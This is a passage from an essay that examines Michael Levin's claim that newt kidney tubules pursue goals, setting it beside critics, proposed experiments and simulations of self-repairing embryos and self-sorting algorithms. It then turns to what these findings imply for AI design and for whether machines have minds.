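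The charge is still understandable, because TAME also treats sentience as fundamentally tied to goal-directed activity. Someone who accepts both that link and the claim that a tubule has goals has some reason to wonder whether the tubule is sentient. Levin and Resnik are more cautious, believing that experience appears somewhere on the spectrum of intelligence but having no clear view of how or why. They attribute the lowest degree of intelligence to a thermostat and none to a piece of granite.

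Other critics leave consciousness aside and ask whether a tissue is the right kind of thing to have a goal. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, imagine removing something from its place and putting it down at random within its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce for a time, it is a candidate for having goals. Most whole organisms pass, as do bee colonies and many single cells. Tissues and organs generally fail because they survive only if someone reconnects them correctly, as when a skin graft needs a blood supply.

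A kidney tubule would presumably fail too, since it needs blood vessels and a duct. On this view, any goal belongs to the larva, and assigning it to the tubule mistakes a part for the whole. Bourrat and Barron still allow biologists to speak of parts as if they had goals, as when a textbook says the heart is for pumping blood. Such language is brief and can suggest experiments, but it can also mislead. For example, biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen, so they overlooked how much the workers control her.

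Levin and Resnik use a looser definition, under which an agent need not be alive, so the disagreement is partly about what "agent" means. Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, so their test would not count a tubule as an agent even if an experimenter found a setpoint for its width and learned to change it. That would be odd to anyone interested in how the width is controlled. Their criticism is relevant to the step from control to mind, because a part can regulate itself very well for an animal's benefit without being an agent itself.

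DiFrisco and Gawne also reject Levin's appeal to a continuum. They argue that although birds evolved flight in small steps, saying that their wingless ancestors could already fly a little explains nothing. Levin and Resnik answer that ion channels, electrical connections between cells and other components of the brain existed long before brains did, and that they carry signals in bacterial colonies. This is good evidence that the parts are old, but whether cognition is also old depends on what the parts did together, and the comparison with flight rightly leaves that open.

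### Experiments that would separate the views

One useful experiment would be to enlarge the cells after the tubule has formed. Treatments that double the chromosomes of dividing cells, like the pressure Held used on fly embryos, might do this in a patch of a newt's kidney. If the tubules there widened and stayed wide, the larva probably fixes their width only once, as they form. If they widened and then returned to normal, some form of control must continue in the finished tubules. That return would correct an error, which Fankhauser's larvae were never seen to do, but a balance between pressure and tension could also produce it.

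A lasting disturbance would distinguish these two possibilities better. Suppose an experimenter slightly weakened the ion pumps and kept them weak, keeping the pressure in the lumen low. If the tube's width depends only on the balance of forces, the lumen should narrow and stay narrow. The wall of a tube with a setpoint for width should instead relax until the lumen returns to its normal width, despite the low pressure. The experimenter would have to measure the pressure throughout, because other pumps might restore it.

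Grafts could show where the information about tubule width comes from. Liu and colleagues suggest grafting the embryonic neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, between frogs of different ploidy and between species to study the control of brain size. For the kidney, a graft between diploid and pentaploid newts would reveal little, because their tubules are equally wide. A graft between species whose tubules differ in width would be more informative. The surrounding tissue would have to supply the information if the graft took on the host's width, whereas the grafted cells would have to carry it if the graft kept the donor's.

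The most direct test of Levin's view would be to find and alter a sensor of tubule diameter. The cilia of kidney cells are a reasonable place to look, because several inherited cystic diseases involve proteins found there, and Echeverría-Alar and colleagues report that some of these proteins probably help cells sense fluid flow. Altering the sensor should give the tubule a new setpoint that it returns to after damage, not just widen it. In *inv* mutant mice, the tubules start to widen about a week after birth and have become severe cysts by day 30, which looks more like a loss of control than a new setpoint.

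## From newt tissue to artificial intelligence

Levin wants researchers to test machines the same way they test tissues, by disturbing them and seeing what they do. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to reach a fixed goal in different ways, the definition doesn't require neurons or evolution, so it doesn't exclude a computer program. Researchers would then need experiments to find out how much intelligence a program has, if any.

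In an interview with the website Thought Economics, Levin extends his continuum of minds to machines and expects anyone who believes in a sharp boundary to argue for it. He asks what proteins can do for a mind that silicon can't, and thinks nobody has a good answer. This removes one reason for excluding machines without showing that any particular machine belongs on the continuum.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that engineers could improve AI by copying living tissue, that robustness is evidence of goals, and that machines have minds. Each needs its own evidence, and the newt findings support some of these claims more than others.

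### Design lessons from living tissue

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, present the newt's tubules as an example of flexible problem solving, alongside tadpoles that see through eyes on their tails. To compare such different systems, they use the "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium's cone covers the local concentration of sugar, while a person's can include world food prices in the coming century. A cone can be large in space but small in time, like that of a honey bee, which can navigate over a wide area but has little reach into the past or future.

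The cone compares the sizes of goals, so a researcher must first establish that a system has a goal, and nobody has done this for the tubule. Pezzulo and Levin also extend James's definition to include scalability, the capacity to take on new kinds of problems and set new goals. They cite the tubules among their examples of how life expands what is possible, but a pentaploid larva builds the same tube as any other newt, which shows flexibility at most.

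They draw five design principles from biology and contrast each with current AI:

| Principle | In organisms | Pezzulo and Levin's criticism of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | They maintain themselves and set their own goals | People choose the data, tasks and rewards |
| Self-assembly | Active cells combine, and new abilities build on old ones | A central program runs on inert hardware |
| Continuous rebuilding | Bodies and memories are remade from unreliable parts | Systems forget old skills and struggle with change |
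| Use of physical limits | Scarce energy and body mechanics guide behaviour | Designs that exploit physics are still marginal |
| Pervasive signalling | Goals of the whole guide the parts | Connections and learning rules are mostly fixed |

If the tubule's width comes from a balance of pressure and tension, the tubule uses physics without needing a goal. It is poor evidence of rebuilding, because nobody has seen a polyploid tubule correct its width.

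Pezzulo and Levin declare that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on bio-inspired AI. Levin co-founded the company and owns shares in it, according to a disclosure by Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) in *On Growth and Form, and Function*. He therefore has a financial interest in the view that AI should learn from tissue. This makes independent tests of the view more valuable, though it doesn't make the view wrong.

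Pezzulo and Levin write that biological flexibility and scalability are "largely unparalleled in current AI systems". The claim about flexibility may be too strong. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Later agents have done better. They came from the mainstream approach that Pezzulo and Levin criticise, so the principles Pezzulo and Levin propose don't seem necessary for at least some flexible work.

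The agents still have weaknesses of the kind Pezzulo and Levin describe. The models behind them generally stop learning when their training ends, whereas animals keep learning throughout their lives. Clients also set the goals of the freelance projects, so success on them is weak evidence of autonomy. Pezzulo and Levin allow that generative AI may be very flexible within tasks that people define, and that newer training methods are making it more autonomous.

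### When selection sees the repaired body

Levin has an evolutionary reason for valuing adaptable parts. Mutations change genomes, but selection acts on bodies, and Levin (2023), in *Darwin's agential materials*, argues that biologists have neglected what cells do between the two. Suppose a mutation puts an organ in the wrong place and the tissue moves it back. Selection then acts on the repaired body, so the genetic fault can spread, and evolution improves the cells' ability to make repairs instead of removing the fault.

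Shreesha and Levin (2023), in *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*, simulated this process. Each virtual embryo was a row of numbered cells, and the ideal body had its numbers in ascending order. "Hardwired" embryos kept the order they inherited. "Competent" ones could swap neighbouring cells a limited number of times before selection. The fittest 10 per cent in each generation became parents and passed on their original order, not the repaired one.

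Shreesha (2023), in *Role of Morphogenetic Competency on Evolution*, a thesis that Levin supervised, gives the details. There were 50 cells in each embryo and usually 100 embryos in a population. If *q* is the proportion of pairs of cells in the right order, an embryo's fitness is

*f* = 9^*q* / 9

A perfect embryo scores 1. In a random one, about half the pairs are in order, so it scores about one third. The best embryo in each population improved much faster when more swaps were allowed:

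| Swaps allowed | Generations to reach 0.9 | Generations to reach 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 250 |
| 20 | 36 | 93 |
| 100 | 19 | 37 |
| 400 | 2 | 5 |

The inherited order improved for a few generations and then stalled, as Levin's argument predicts. In another experiment, Shreesha let the number of swaps evolve from a starting range of 1 to 15. The number settled at about 470, and within about 20 generations the quality of an embryo's genome no longer predicted the quality of its body.

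In mixed populations of 200, competent embryos took over with 10 swaps each when they made up 30 per cent of the population at the start, but failed to take over even with 95 swaps each when they started at 2.5 per cent.

The main result reversed when Shreesha imposed a fitness penalty of 0.0001 for each swap an embryo was able to make, so that an allowance of 470 swaps lowered fitness by only 0.047. Bodies still became perfect within 20 generations, but over 3,000 generations the genomes went on improving and the number of swaps fell. This is the Baldwin effect, in which inheritance gradually takes over what individuals first achieved by adapting. Nobody knows how much of a burden such repairs place on real cells, so the simulations can't show which outcome to expect in animals. Shreesha and Levin suggest that the outcome without a penalty explains why planarians have disorderly genomes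 but very reliable bodies.

Extra chromosomes that leave a newt's kidney tubules normal could escape selection on kidney shape. They would still be subject to selection on the whole animal if polyploid newts tire as easily as triploid zebrafish do.

Engineers can speed up an evolutionary search by letting each candidate improve itself before selection. But Shreesha and Levin wrote both the repair rule and the fitness rule, so every swap moved an embryo towards the rewarded order. A random row of 50 numbers needs about 612 neighbour swaps to sort completely, so an embryo allowed 400 swaps can get roughly two thirds of the way there before any selection.

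In *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence* (2024), Hartl, Risi and Levin avoided this by letting the cells' own rules evolve. They cite amphibians' tolerance of altered cell size as one motivation. Their virtual cells had to form a Czech flag on an eight-by-eight grid, and each cell used a small neural network to respond to its neighbours. The researchers varied the probability that a cell's chosen action took effect, from zero, where the genome alone set the pattern, to one. The flag evolved much faster when the cells could act, and the evolved rules adapted well to changed conditions. This is better evidence that evolving rules for the parts can be easier than evolving the finished pattern, although neither simulation included cells of different sizes.

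### Artificial cells that grow pictures

In the 2026 study, Hartl, Montero and their colleagues trained similar cells with backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. They consider it more reliable than evolution for this purpose. A single cell on a 67-by-67 grid grew into an emoji. Every cell used the same network, with about 12,400 adjustable numbers, and responded only to its immediate surroundings.

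The researchers then looked for a small change to the network that would make a fish emoji wider or taller. A correction of 320 numbers was enough for each direction. These corrections also worked at sizes outside the training set and, without further training, on a lizard and a fire extinguisher whose networks shared the same base. The researchers borrowed the method, low-rank adaptation, from AI, where engineers use it to adjust large language models.

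Researchers lack a way to adjust the size of the newt's tubule, but finding one would not prove that the tissue stores a target size. When Hartl and colleagues analysed about 25,000 trained networks, they found other changes that also altered width and height but had little in common with the first ones. Size therefore depended on the network in several ways and did not have to be stored as a single number, and the same could be true of the tubule.

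The artificial cells were also much less adaptable than living tissue. Uncoordinated changes to their network usually spoiled the pattern, and the researchers failed to find a general way to make networks regenerate if they couldn't already. The grid doesn't simulate physical forces, so the study can't test whether pressure or tension keeps a tube at a constant width.

Engineers might want to build structures that, like the newt's kidney tubules, tolerate parts 2.5 times the normal volume. They can't learn how from the newt, because nobody knows how its tubules do it. The simulations offer more practical guidance, but they have not shown that tissue-like designs outperform the best existing AI.

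### Numbers that sort themselves

Robust behaviour may look like the pursuit of a goal even in a very simple program. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) removed the central controller from three standard methods for sorting numbers, so that each number in the list followed its own rule. In the simplest version, bubble sort, a number compared itself with its neighbours and swapped places if they were in the wrong order. The researchers then "froze" some numbers so that they could no longer start a move. Some frozen numbers could still be moved by others, while the rest could not move at all.

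The self-sorting lists ended up with fewer errors (numbers smaller than the one before them) than the conventional versions. Over 100 runs, the self-sorting bubble sort averaged no errors with one movable frozen number and 2.64 with three. When the frozen numbers were stuck, the averages were 1.91 and 5.37.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for "delayed gratification", in which a list becomes less orderly before it improves. For example, a number that can't move into a frozen number's place may take the next place along, which makes the order worse until other numbers move. The researchers subtracted each loss of order from the gain that followed and divided the result by the loss. For the self-sorting bubble sort, this score rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. The score rose less for a second method and showed no clear trend for the third.

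In another test, numbers in the same list followed different sorting rules. Numbers with the same rule tended to cluster during sorting. In one mixture, the proportion of neighbours with matching rules rose from 0.50 to a peak of 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two rules were identical. This is probably because one rule moves numbers into place faster, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. In the Thought Economics interview, Levin says that these algorithms do things that are "not in the code". The code contains no instruction to cluster, but the clustering still results from its rules.

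The study makes robustness weaker evidence of feedback. Zhang and colleagues stress that their self-sorting rules include no check on whether a move has helped, yet the lists still get round obstacles. They call the sorted order a goal in the minimal sense of a state that a system can reach despite difficulties. The newt's tubule has a goal in that sense too, but a system with a setpoint must also act on its distance from the target. If a list can get round obstacles without doing so, a normal tubule in a polyploid larva is weak evidence that its cells measure width.

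### Thermostats and fault-tolerant software

A thermostat returns a room to the same temperature from many starting points. Fault-tolerant software fits James's criterion even better, because a network can send its data by another route when a connection fails. If both count as intelligent, the criterion may seem too weak for us to learn anything interesting about newts from it.

Levin accepts this consequence but says that intelligence comes in degrees and that a thermostat has very little. The criterion can also exclude things. Pezzulo and Levin say that a loop that repeats an operation on each number in a list may show no flexibility, although they would still test it. They hold that the right level of description is the one that best helps people predict and control a system. Zhang and colleagues add that overestimating a system wastes effort, while underestimating it means missing what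 it can do.

This answer is consistent, but under it the word "intelligent" means little until someone measures the degree of intelligence, and nobody has done that for the newt. The practical test can also count against describing a system in terms of goals. An engineer who knows a network's routing rules can predict its detours exactly, so saying that the network "wants" to deliver the data is only shorthand.

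Describing tissue by its goals may be more useful because so much of its mechanism is unknown. Levin would add that goals can remain useful once the mechanism is known, since even a complete account of a person's chemistry would be a poor way to predict their plans.

### Whether machines have minds

Levin argues in the interview that if a few lines of sorting code can do things their authors did not expect, people should be humble about models with a trillion parameters. He suggests that a language model's words may have little to do with any mind it has, because training forces it to produce them. He says that how closely the two are connected is an open scientific question.

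If he is right, what a chatbot says about whether it has a mind is poor evidence either way. Researchers would need other evidence, and the clustering of numbers in a list is not promising, because differences in speed can explain it. Levin says that most organs of the body also meet the criteria people use to credit one another with minds. Someone who doubts that a liver has experiences could reasonably conclude that the criteria are too broad.

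Pezzulo and Levin propose comparing organisms and machines on flexibility, scalability and autonomy by disturbing them, using control conditions and analysing their failures. These tests could show what a system can do, but not whether it feels anything. Zhang and colleagues set that question aside.

The newts provide no evidence that any machine has experiences. If "mind" means only the ability to solve problems, and Levin's reading of the tubule is correct, they might help show that a mind doesn't need a brain. But an AI agent that completes a freelance project to a professional standard is much more direct evidence of problem solving in machines.
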